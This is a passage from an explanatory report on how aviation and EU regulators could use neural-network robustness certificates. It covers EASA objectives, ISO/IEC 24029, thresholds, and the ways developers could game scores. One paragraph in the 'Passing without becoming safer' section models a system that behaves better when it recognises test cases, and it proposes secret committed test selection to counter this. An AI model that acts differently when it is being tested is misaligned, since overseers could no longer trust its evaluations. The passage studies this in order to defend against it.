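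EASA distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which is the trained model converted and compiled for the target hardware. Applicants should check both, which addresses many of the gaps that rounding and quantisation can cause.

It also distinguishes stability under expected input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, from robustness under adverse conditions, such as snow or fog in front of a camera. The table shows how much a result of the form "robust within X of D" helps with the main objectives.

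| Objective | What the applicant should show | What the result contributes |
|---|---|---|
| LM-12 (trained model) and IMP-09 (inference model) | Stability under expected input fluctuations, across the operational design domain (ODD) | Direct evidence around the points of D, if X covers the fluctuations |
| LM-13 (trained model) | Robustness in adverse conditions, including inputs from outside the ODD and adversarial cases | Evidence about adversarial cases |
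| IMP-10 (inference model) | Robustness in adverse conditions | Very little, because fog and snow are usually far outside the balls |
| IMP-06 | Conversion and optimisation have not harmed the model's properties | A precise property to preserve |
| DM-08 | The test data cover the whole ODD | Nothing, because the result takes D as given |
| LM-16 | Verification is complete, and the stability checks cover the whole ODD | Part of the coverage |

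Machine-learning researchers' robustness certificates are mostly evidence of what EASA calls *stability*. If an applicant submitted one as the only evidence for LM-13, the evidence would not cover the effects of weather.

LM-11 covers another kind of stability, that of the learning algorithm. The applicant should analyse how the trained model changes if some training data or the random starting weights change. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks, which differed only in their random seed, would be relevant evidence for this objective, though rather unfavourable. Proofs about one trained network do not show whether the learning algorithm is stable.

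*MLEAP Final Report*, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, came from a two-year research project for EASA on how applicants could meet the harder objectives. It points out that ISO and IEC tend to use "robustness" for both stability and what EASA calls robustness, since they expect a system to keep performing under any conditions. A claim of robustness in the ISO sense therefore has to cover both sensor noise and fog, whereas EASA would treat the evidence about noise as evidence of stability.

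### Where EASA names formal methods

Under LM-13, EASA mentions formal methods as a promising way to comply, although it considers them limited to local evaluations at present. In its example, an optimisation tool searches for inputs that the model gets wrong, and the developer adds these to the training data and retrains the model. This uses a verifier to attack the model and leaves out the verifier's main advantage, proving that no such inputs exist. Any earlier proofs also do not apply to the retrained model, and the added inputs can no longer serve as test data, because EASA wants the test set to share no points with the training set.

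EASA uses stronger wording under IMP-06, where it expects specific verification methods, such as formal ones, to be necessary. The applicant lists the properties that the inference model should keep, then shows that it still has them, within stated tolerances. For certified points, the applicant could do this by proving a limit on how much quantisation can lower the margin.

EASA's introduction to this step also allows the easier option of running both models on the same test set and showing that the results match. Matching results are reasonable evidence that accuracy hasn't changed, but weak evidence that a certified radius still holds, because the two models could still give different outputs for inputs very close to a test image.

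EASA does not mention formal methods under LM-12 or IMP-09, which is strange because proofs around data points fit best there. Belkacem and colleagues fill that gap by rating both formal and statistical methods as suitable for checking the stability of trained and inference models. They have limited confidence in empirical methods such as field trials. They recommend statistical methods, supported by formal ones, for exploring rare combinations of conditions. After experiments on aviation cases, including the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, they also conclude that EASA's stability and robustness requirements can be applied in practice. Numalis, one of the three organisations behind the project, sells a verification tool, so it has a commercial interest in optimism about such tools. The ratings still seem fair. For example, the project rates formal methods as unsuitable for checking the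 stability of the training algorithm, because the algorithm is probably too large.

### Who chooses X

Under EASA's LM-02, the applicant states which metrics it will use to measure stability and robustness and what levels are acceptable. EASA adds that these levels generally depend on the use, and that perturbations in stability checks should be representative of the ODD. Its learning-assurance objectives don't specify a radius, distance measure or minimum share of D.

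The link to the ODD still rules out some choices. Suppose a sensor can misread a distance by 2 metres in normal use. An applicant who verified stability only for errors of up to 0.5 metres would not have met LM-02. But if one applicant declared that 90% of test points had to be stable, and another with the same sensor declared 99%, EASA could not tell from the objective alone which of them was right.

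There is also a gap for models that a company buys ready to run, with the inference model included. EASA exempts these from LM-12 and LM-13 and relies on checks of the inference model instead. The tests suggested for IMP-10 include bad weather and inputs from outside the ODD, but adversarial cases appear only under LM-13. An applicant could therefore follow the suggestions for a bought-in model without testing it against adversarial inputs. The separate security objectives might cover this, but an authority should ask whether the applicant ran such tests.

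### Covering the operational design domain

EASA's objectives DM-08 and LM-16 are the hardest to meet with a robustness result around the dataset D. An operational design domain (ODD) consists of ranges of operating parameters, such as altitude, time of day and visibility. To check that the data cover the ODD, EASA suggests dividing these ranges into cells and counting the data points in each.

Five parameters with ten levels each give 100,000 cells, so a test set of 10,000 images leaves at least 90% of them empty. For the model's *performance*, LM-16 calls only for tests that cover every combination of levels for each pair of parameters. Five parameters form ten pairs, each with 100 combinations, and about 120 well-chosen test cases can include all 1,000. Such a test set might contain no image that combines low sun, rain and a wet runway.

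LM-16 calls for *stability* verification that covers the whole ODD. This is possible for a small network that takes a few sensor readings, because a verifier can check entire ranges of inputs. It isn't possible for a network that takes camera images, because the balls around the verified images leave large gaps. The most an applicant can realistically do then is verify some images in every cell that matters and report the share that passed in each.

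Belkacem and colleagues looked for better ways to measure coverage. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and tried a range of methods on tables, images and speech. No method was enough on its own, and all needed expert analysis. The applicant and the authority will therefore have to agree on what counts as coverage for each project.

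EASA also asks for a guarantee about new inputs. LM-04 calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning a limit on how much worse the model may do in operation than in development. One formula in the paper bounds this gap by

√( (d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance of error and d measures the complexity of the family of models. With d = 100,000, a million examples and δ = 1%, the bound is 55 percentage points, which is useless. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and suggests using a large independent test set instead. In the experiments by Belkacem and colleagues, the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.

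### From guidance to rules

EASA's first step towards binding rules is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft dated 10 November 2025 (*Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal. It sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI, and the second stage will connect them to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

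In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the training-industry publisher Halldale, EASA explains that the proposed framework includes verifying performance and robustness, and monitoring systems in use. Organisations would define their own measurable performance indicators. The proposal also addresses behaviour on data from outside the intended domain. At first, EASA would limit how critical a system's function may be, and it would not allow models to learn during operation. This ban helps anyone who relies on certificates, since each certificate holds for one fixed set of weights.

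The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI systems to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and considers "black box" models unsuitable. Robustness proofs would satisfy only part of this, because they establish how the output behaves near known inputs but don't show a pilot why the system gave a particular answer.

The comment period for the NPA closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September, EASA had yet to publish its responses or the second proposal. The aviation rules could therefore still change substantially.

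EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Reinforcement learning fits the "within X of D" form poorly because a controller that learns by trial and error usually has no labelled dataset. An applicant would have to decide which situations make up D and what the right action is in each.

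In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. They include how the applicant verified the model's robustness, whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment. An applicant with only a certified accuracy figure could answer the first question but would struggle with the other two.

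### The missing industry standard

Aviation regulators usually rely on industry standards for the details, as they do with DO-178C for conventional software. The equivalent for machine learning will be ED-324, also known as ARP6983, which the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE are writing together. The target for publication had been June 2026, but by then ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides, gave the end of the year. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and example uses are due in mid-2027.

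Until ED-324 is available, applicants have EASA's objectives but no agreed way to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise notes the lack of regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* concentrates on the evidence needed for specific uses, starting with lower-risk ones, and leaves broader standards for later. It has no counterpart to IMP-09 or LM-16, so an American applicant has more freedom to propose a robustness result as evidence but knows less in advance about what the FAA will accept. The same industry group is writing ARP6983 for both the US and Europe, so the two approaches may converge once it is published.

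The UK CAA's *Special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* refers to the first issue of EASA's concept paper as a first set of usable guidance. A special condition is an extra requirement for a design feature that existing rules do not cover.

### ISO/IEC 24029

The international standards most closely related to a robustness claim are the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, which applies to any industry. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, contains no requirements. It describes statistical, formal and empirical methods and a general process of stating the robustness goal, planning and running the tests, and interpreting the results.

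Part 2, from 2023, is a full standard on using formal methods. The user first defines a domain, the set of inputs to be covered, such as a ball of radius X around a data point. The standard describes four kinds of property to check in that domain. The small network from earlier, with margin ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1, can illustrate the first three. Within 0.2 of the point (1, 0), its margin equals 2x₁ − 1.

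- *Stability* asks whether the output stays the same throughout the domain. The margin never falls below 0.6, so the class does not change.
- *Sensitivity* asks how much the output varies. The margin ranges from 0.6 to 1.4, so it moves by at most 0.4 in either direction.
- *Relevance* asks which inputs are responsible for the output. Here all the variation comes from x₁, because x₂ cancels out. An engineer can compare this with what ought to matter. If x₂ were the reading that should decide the answer, the network would be stable for the wrong reason.
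- *Reachability* concerns a network that acts repeatedly in an environment. A verifier might start from every gap of 40 to 50 metres between two cars and check whether the controller could ever let the gap fall below 5 metres.

Reachability is the closest of the four to a statement about safety, but it also requires a model of the environment. Belkacem and colleagues consider only formal methods suitable for it, because it requires strong guarantees.

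The standard's stability criterion does not use the correct label, so an engineer who cites Part 2 in a safety case still has to check the labels. Conforming to the standard shows that the engineer used formal methods in an orderly way, but the user chooses the size of the domain, so a result at X = 0.0001 could conform as easily as one at X = 0.1.

Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, so developers who rely on random sampling or randomised smoothing do not yet have an equivalent of Part 2. This gap matters because sampling is the only option for many large models, and developers can easily confuse a bound on the failure rate with a guaranteed radius.

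A separate ISO/IEC draft, DTS 42119-3, covers verification and validation of AI systems in general. It names formal verification as a way to demonstrate robustness, especially in safety-critical applications.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to many industries. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices.

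The article has separate requirements for accidental problems and deliberate attacks. Systems have to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. A safety case that relies on an independent laser scanner could meet this part without any proof about the network. For attacks, the article calls for measures against "adversarial examples", where appropriate, and against poisoned training data. A certificate of robustness within radius X could support a claim about adversarial examples if the provider can justify X as a limit on the attacker, but it would not cover poisoning.

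Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not set a numerical threshold or prescribe a test. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the Act's transparency rules require those instructions to include information about the robustness that providers tested. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.

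The details are supposed to come from standards that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it can presume that the system meets the corresponding requirement. CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and the lack of standards was one of its main reasons.

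Most of the EU's high-risk AI provisions were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to Council of the EU documents. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in *The National Law Review* in July 2026, reports that the amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

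*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that a robustness requirement needs test suites, fault models and acceptance criteria, all documented and reproducible. A complete robustness report already includes the test suite (D together with the verifier and its settings) and the fault model (the distance measure with its radius X). It lacks an acceptance criterion, such as a minimum certified accuracy, which a European standard could either set or leave to the provider again.

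Article 15 applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 of the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements, so Article 15 will affect aircraft manufacturers through EASA's specifications.

### Numbers, methods and documents

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which writes common standards for Europe's space agencies and industry, published a machine learning handbook in 2024. Its handbooks are advisory, so a customer who wants proof that a satellite's fault detector is stable has to ask for it in the contract.

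The table compares the published texts, leaving out the unfinished ED-324 and the drafts.

| Text | Status | Sets a number for robustness? | Requires a method? | What the developer has to document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | No, the applicant proposes levels | Expects methods such as formal verification for IMP-06; suggests them for LM-13 | Metrics, acceptable levels and verification results |
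| FAA roadmap | Plan | No | No | Depends on the project |
| ISO/IEC 24029, Part 1 | Technical report | No | No, it describes several | Nothing compulsory |
| ISO/IEC 24029, Part 2 | Voluntary standard | No | Yes, formal methods | The domain, the property and the result |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | No | No, but it calls for measures against attacks where appropriate | Accuracy levels and metrics; tested robustness under the transparency rules |
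| European space handbook | Guidance | No | No | Whatever the contract requires |

Only one text in the table requires formal methods, and it is voluntary. The only binding law does not specify a method. EASA's concept paper comes closest to combining a method with an authority that can refuse approval. But there is no published figure for an acceptable X or for the share of D that must pass, so an applicant still has to persuade EASA that both are good enough.

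## How an authority could set thresholds and use the results

An authority could use robustness results in at least four ways if it didn't want each applicant to choose X and the required share of D.

| Use | Who chooses D and X | What the authority must see | What it can check itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass mark, such as 90% of D certified at X | The authority chooses both | The result for every point, including unresolved ones | Every proof, if it has the weights; otherwise only whether attacks succeed |
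| Compulsory disclosure of the full curve | The authority chooses D, and nobody has to choose X | Each point's class and certified radius | Whether the curve matches these radii, and a sample of the radii |
| A limit on where the system may operate | The authority chooses D for each condition; the developer measures X and the authority confirms it | Results for each condition, and evidence that the system detects when it leaves them | Records from use |
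| A re-test after each update | The authority keeps X and draws new points for D | Every attempt, including failed ones | Whether the system in use runs the tested weights |

A pass mark is the easiest option to enforce, but it has to allow for sampling error. Suppose D is a random sample of 1,000 points and the pass mark is 90%. A model whose true certified share is 89% would pass about one time in six. Requiring about 916 certified points instead of 900 would keep the chance of passing a model whose true share is below 90% to at most about 5%.

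The pass mark can depend partly on what the developer claims. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a proposal for automating checks under the EU AI Act, sets it at the developer's claimed robustness minus a declared tolerance, but never below a floor taken from a published benchmark or a standard. If a developer claims 92% with a tolerance of 3 points and the floor is 85%, the pass mark is 89%. A developer who claims only 80% still has to reach 85%, so the authority must choose the floor carefully.

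Disclosure suits products whose buyers can compare them, but the developer must publish the whole curve of certified accuracy against radius, because an average radius can be very misleading. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compared two classifiers on a problem with two equally common classes. One always gave the same answer, and the other was right on 90% of noisy copies of every input. With 50 noisy copies per input, the constant classifier had the larger average radius, 0.565 against 0.544. It had the smaller one with 100 copies and the larger one again with 200. Buyers could see from its curve that it was the worse classifier, because its certified accuracy never exceeds 50%.

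When certified accuracy varies between conditions, an authority could approve a model only for those where it is high enough. If a road-sign classifier has a certified accuracy of 96% in clear daylight, 91% in rain and 58% in low sun, the authority could approve it for the first two conditions only. The car would then have to detect low sun and stop relying on the classifier.

A developer who keeps re-testing unacceptable versions will eventually pass one by luck. If 20 unacceptable versions each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) simulated series of 24 re-tests. About 30% of the versions had a failure rate exactly at the limit, which counted as unacceptable.

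| Rule for the permitted error at each test | Series in which an unacceptable version passed | Acceptable versions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Same every time | 23% | 94% |
| Halved every time | 1% | 21% |
| Reduced after a failure, partly restored after a pass | 34% | 92% |

The last rule limits the share of passes that are wrong, but not the chance of at least one wrong pass. That chance seems more important for a car's brakes, where one bad version could reach a whole fleet. An authority could require larger tests to keep it low while rejecting fewer good versions.

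### Levy and Perl's two-stage test

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed a two-stage procedure that separates choosing a threshold from testing the system. In Stage One, an authority publicly sets the threshold, which is an acceptable failure probability, and a perturbation domain, which is the set of input changes the system has to withstand. They compare this to setting a speed limit, where society accepts the accidents that still happen at the permitted speed. In Stage Two, the developer runs the sampling tools RoMA and gRoMA, which need only the model's outputs. The system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the threshold. Anyone who can query the system can repeat the test with the same published threshold and domain.

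Their illustration is an emergency braking system that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide it between three faults: glare, a scratched lens and thermal noise in the sensor. Each fault's failure rate counts in proportion to how often the fault occurs. Suppose glare is present 1% of the time, scratches 0.1% and thermal noise always. If each fault gets a third of the budget, the permitted failure rates while it is present are:

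- 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for glare;
- 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for scratches;
- 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for thermal noise.

The developer then takes pedestrian images that the network classifies correctly, perturbs them and calculates the bound. Levy and Perl call this a proof of concept, but they don't report a measured certification result, a failure rate or the number of images.

The test starts from correctly classified images, so the authority would need a separate limit on ordinary errors, such as pedestrians the network misses in unaltered pictures.

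### From failures per hour to failures per image

The threshold is a rate per hour, but the test measures a rate per image, and Levy and Perl compare the two without converting. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If frames are independent and any single error counts as a failure, the permitted rate is

10⁻⁹ / 108,000 ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per frame

Showing this by counting failures would require about 5 × 10¹⁴ independent test images with none, or some 1,600 years of testing at 10,000 images a second. A network with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per *image* would fail about once every 9,300 hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would then have 108 failures a day, whereas the hourly target allows one every 1,000 days.

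A limit of 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ may be far too strict, though, because one bad frame rarely causes a crash. Suppose the brakes fail to act only if the network misses a pedestrian in ten frames in a row. If the misses were independent, an error rate of 4% per frame would meet the hourly target. But they are not independent, because a network that misses a pedestrian in dark clothes in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

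The encounter is a more sensible unit. If a car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, the target allows it to miss one such encounter in a million. Ruling out a higher rate with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million independent encounters without a miss. That is still a lot, but a simulator could produce them if the authority trusted it. Unnecessary braking needs its own limit because it can also happen outside these encounters. An authority that publishes a threshold therefore has to state what counts as a trial and as a failure.

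### The case for a public threshold

Levy and Perl's test covers random faults but not deliberate attacks. An authority concerned about attacks would need a second requirement, such as a minimum certified accuracy or a pass in Feng and colleagues' PROSAC test, which covers only named attacks.

Levy and Perl acknowledge several other weaknesses. Industry has not adopted RoMA or gRoMA, and if the perturbation domain is badly chosen, the certificate would show compliance with the wrong measure. The certificate doesn't cover unfamiliar conditions and becomes invalid if the environment changes substantially. The bound is also conservative enough to reject safe models, and there is always a small chance that an unsafe model will pass.

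Their remedy for scores that don't follow a normal curve is more worrying. It is to narrow the perturbation domain until the scores look normal and mark the rest as uncertified. If scratches caused the problem, the braking system could get a certificate that covers everything except scratches. An authority should count the uncertified part as a failure unless the system can detect those conditions and respond safely.

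*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which Perl himself co-wrote, raises a more basic objection. It argues that a test can support regulation only if a causal theory connects its results to new cases. For example, we know from physics that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30 km/h, because the forces are smaller. The paper argues that no such theory exists for deep learning, so passing a benchmark of any size is not evidence about future inputs.

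This objection goes too far, because a random sample of real encounters is evidence about further encounters of the same kind, whether or not anyone can explain the network. A proof at radius X even works like the crash test, because it covers every smaller perturbation. The objection is much stronger when conditions change, and neither sampling nor a certificate helps much then.

The two papers also disagree about what to do instead. Stanovsky and colleagues want compulsory human oversight for high-risk uses, while Levy and Perl cite evidence that people who supervise fast automated systems tend to trust them too much. Human approval would come too late for emergency braking anyway.

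The argument for a public threshold doesn't depend on RoMA. Approving a model means accepting some failure rate, and unless the authority states that rate, the developer chooses it by deciding when to stop improving the model. A published figure lets crash victims, insurers and competitors dispute the choice, and lets the authority compare two applicants with the same sensor. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argues in its comments on draft approval rules for automated driving that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers should show that they meet them.

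In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The drafts relied more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a record of the forum's March session on GlobalAutoRegs. That makes sense for a whole vehicle, because one number can't capture all its hazards. An authority could still set a threshold for one component and one type of failure within the safety case.

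### Passing without becoming safer

Once a product's sale depends on a score, developers have a reason to raise the score in the easiest way. The examples below use the earlier dataset of 1,000 points, of which 620 were certified, 250 failed and 130 were unresolved.

| What a developer could do | Effect | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose easy points for D | Removing 200 of the failures raises the score from 62% to 77.5% | A secret dataset that the authority draws from real use |
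| Choose a tiny X | An l-infinity radius below 1/255 covers no 8-bit image except the original | A minimum X based on sensor measurements |
| Train for one distance measure | An l-infinity certificate at 8/255 doesn't cover a change of 9/255 to a single colour value | Requirements in several measures, and for changes such as rotation and blur |
| Leave out timeouts | Removing the unresolved points raises the score to 71.3% | Counting unresolved points as failures, and independent re-running |

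The third row reflects a warning from Cullen and colleagues that an attacker can get around a certificate by switching to another distance measure.

A secret dataset becomes less useful with each result, because the result gives the developer some information about it. The authority should limit the number of attempts, report few details and regularly replace the dataset's points. It also needs points that people have labelled carefully, since a wrong label would lower a correct model's score.

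The authority can re-run a random sample of the proofs instead of covering all of D. If 5% of a developer's claimed proofs were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The authority needs to use the same verifier, settings and time limit as the developer, or it can't tell whether a proof failed because the claim was false or because its computer was slower. Cullen and colleagues suggest the annual verification competition as a template, because it uses shared code and a fixed computing environment.

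Developers can also train a model specifically to score well. Sun and colleagues did this deliberately, reaching a record average certified radius on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images during training and showing the model easy ones more often. A secret dataset wouldn't necessarily expose such a model, because the model would still score well on the easy images in it. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores highly but never learns some difficult faces.

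A separate minimum for each important group would prevent that, but the authority has to test small groups directly. In one of deVadoss's examples, the limit is a 5% failure rate. A system fails on 15% of cases in a group that makes up 1% of its use, and on 2% of the rest. It passes a general test of 400 cases 85% of the time. Checking the group properly takes 312 of its own cases, and a general sample would need 31,200 cases to include that many.

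If the authority relies on the developer's description of how the system will be used, the developer can overstate how often conditions will be easy. In deVadoss's simulations, developers who did this got systems with excessive failure rates approved 46% of the time, compared with 0.2% when they were honest. He proposes comparing the declared mix of conditions with records from use and imposing a penalty that grows with the square of the difference. A large enough penalty brought wrong approvals back to 0.2%, but the evidence is entirely synthetic.

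Another weakness of black-box tests is that a system may behave better when it recognises one. deVadoss models a system whose failure rate is 6% on real cases and 60% lower on test cases it recognises. If it recognises all of them, it has a 74% chance of passing a 400-case test with a 5% failure limit. In his alternative, an auditor secretly selects real cases in advance, locks the selection with a cryptographic commitment and reveals it only after the system has acted. The chance of wrongly passing is then 0.2%. A proof about the weights avoids this problem because it covers what the network computes whether or not it is being tested.

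### Access to weights and trade secrets

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) made an early policy case for claims that outsiders can check. It raised the question of what standard a regulator should use to judge a self-driving car company's safety claims, and recommended a task force on third-party audits. It described formal verification, which provides a mathematical proof under stated assumptions, as the strict form of checking, but mostly dealt with claims that evidence can only make more or less likely.

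Most verifiers require the model's weights to check a robustness proof. A developer may refuse to hand them over because they are valuable, make attacks easier or can reveal training data, such as information about a hospital's patients. The simplest solutions are for the authority's staff to run the verifier on the developer's premises or for both sides to use a laboratory bound by confidentiality.

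Cryptography offers another way. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, present PANDA, which produces a zero-knowledge proof of robustness. Such a proof convinces the person checking it that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it, here the weights. It works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them.
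2. The developer calculates linear bounds around the agreed input, as an ordinary verifier would.
3. PANDA turns each step of that calculation into statements that the authority can check against the commitment.

For a digit classifier with 2.9 million parameters, a proof took just under four minutes to produce and ten seconds to check. At one proof per image, the developer would need about 63 hours on a single processor core to produce proofs for 1,000 images, and the authority would need less than three hours to check them. The timed version used simpler protocols that do not hide the weights, but Zhong and colleagues expect the full version to take only a few times longer.

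PANDA still reveals the network's architecture, and its proofs apply to a version of the network with rounded numbers. Like any incomplete verifier, it also leaves some robust points unproved. The authority also needs evidence that the product contains the committed weights.

These proofs also conflict with keeping the dataset secret, because the developer has to know an input to prove anything about it. The authority could reveal the inputs only after the developer has committed to the weights and can no longer change them, but it could then use each set of inputs only once. Zhong and colleagues mention another system, SecureCROWN, that hides the input from the developer and the weights from the authority, but it assumes that the developer's server follows the protocol.

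Certified radii for individual inputs can help an attacker, so the authority should get the results for each point, but the public should get only the curve.

### What a pass means for liability

Levy and Perl expect a certified failure rate to become a benchmark that courts can use, but leave the details to others. They want the developer to bear most of the responsibility, because the developer can test the model and users can't.

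deVadoss proposes giving each approval an expiry date. In the United States, breaking a safety regulation can count as negligence in itself if the rule was meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Under his proposal, a company that kept using a system after its approval expired, or after a monitor had raised an alarm, would have broken such a rule. A court wouldn't need to decide whether the company had behaved reasonably. Aircraft already work in a similar way, since a standard US airworthiness certificate is valid only while the owner carries out the required maintenance.

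It is harder to decide how far a pass should protect a developer. Complete protection would remove the incentive to improve a model beyond the threshold or to report a flaw the test missed, but without any protection, developers would have less reason to submit to a demanding test. A reasonable compromise is to accept a pass as evidence that the developer took care to prevent the failures the test covered. If the braking system passed Levy and Perl's test and then missed a pedestrian because of ordinary sensor noise, the certificate would be relevant to the developer's defence. It would not be relevant if someone had attacked the camera, or if the developer had known about the failure and kept quiet.
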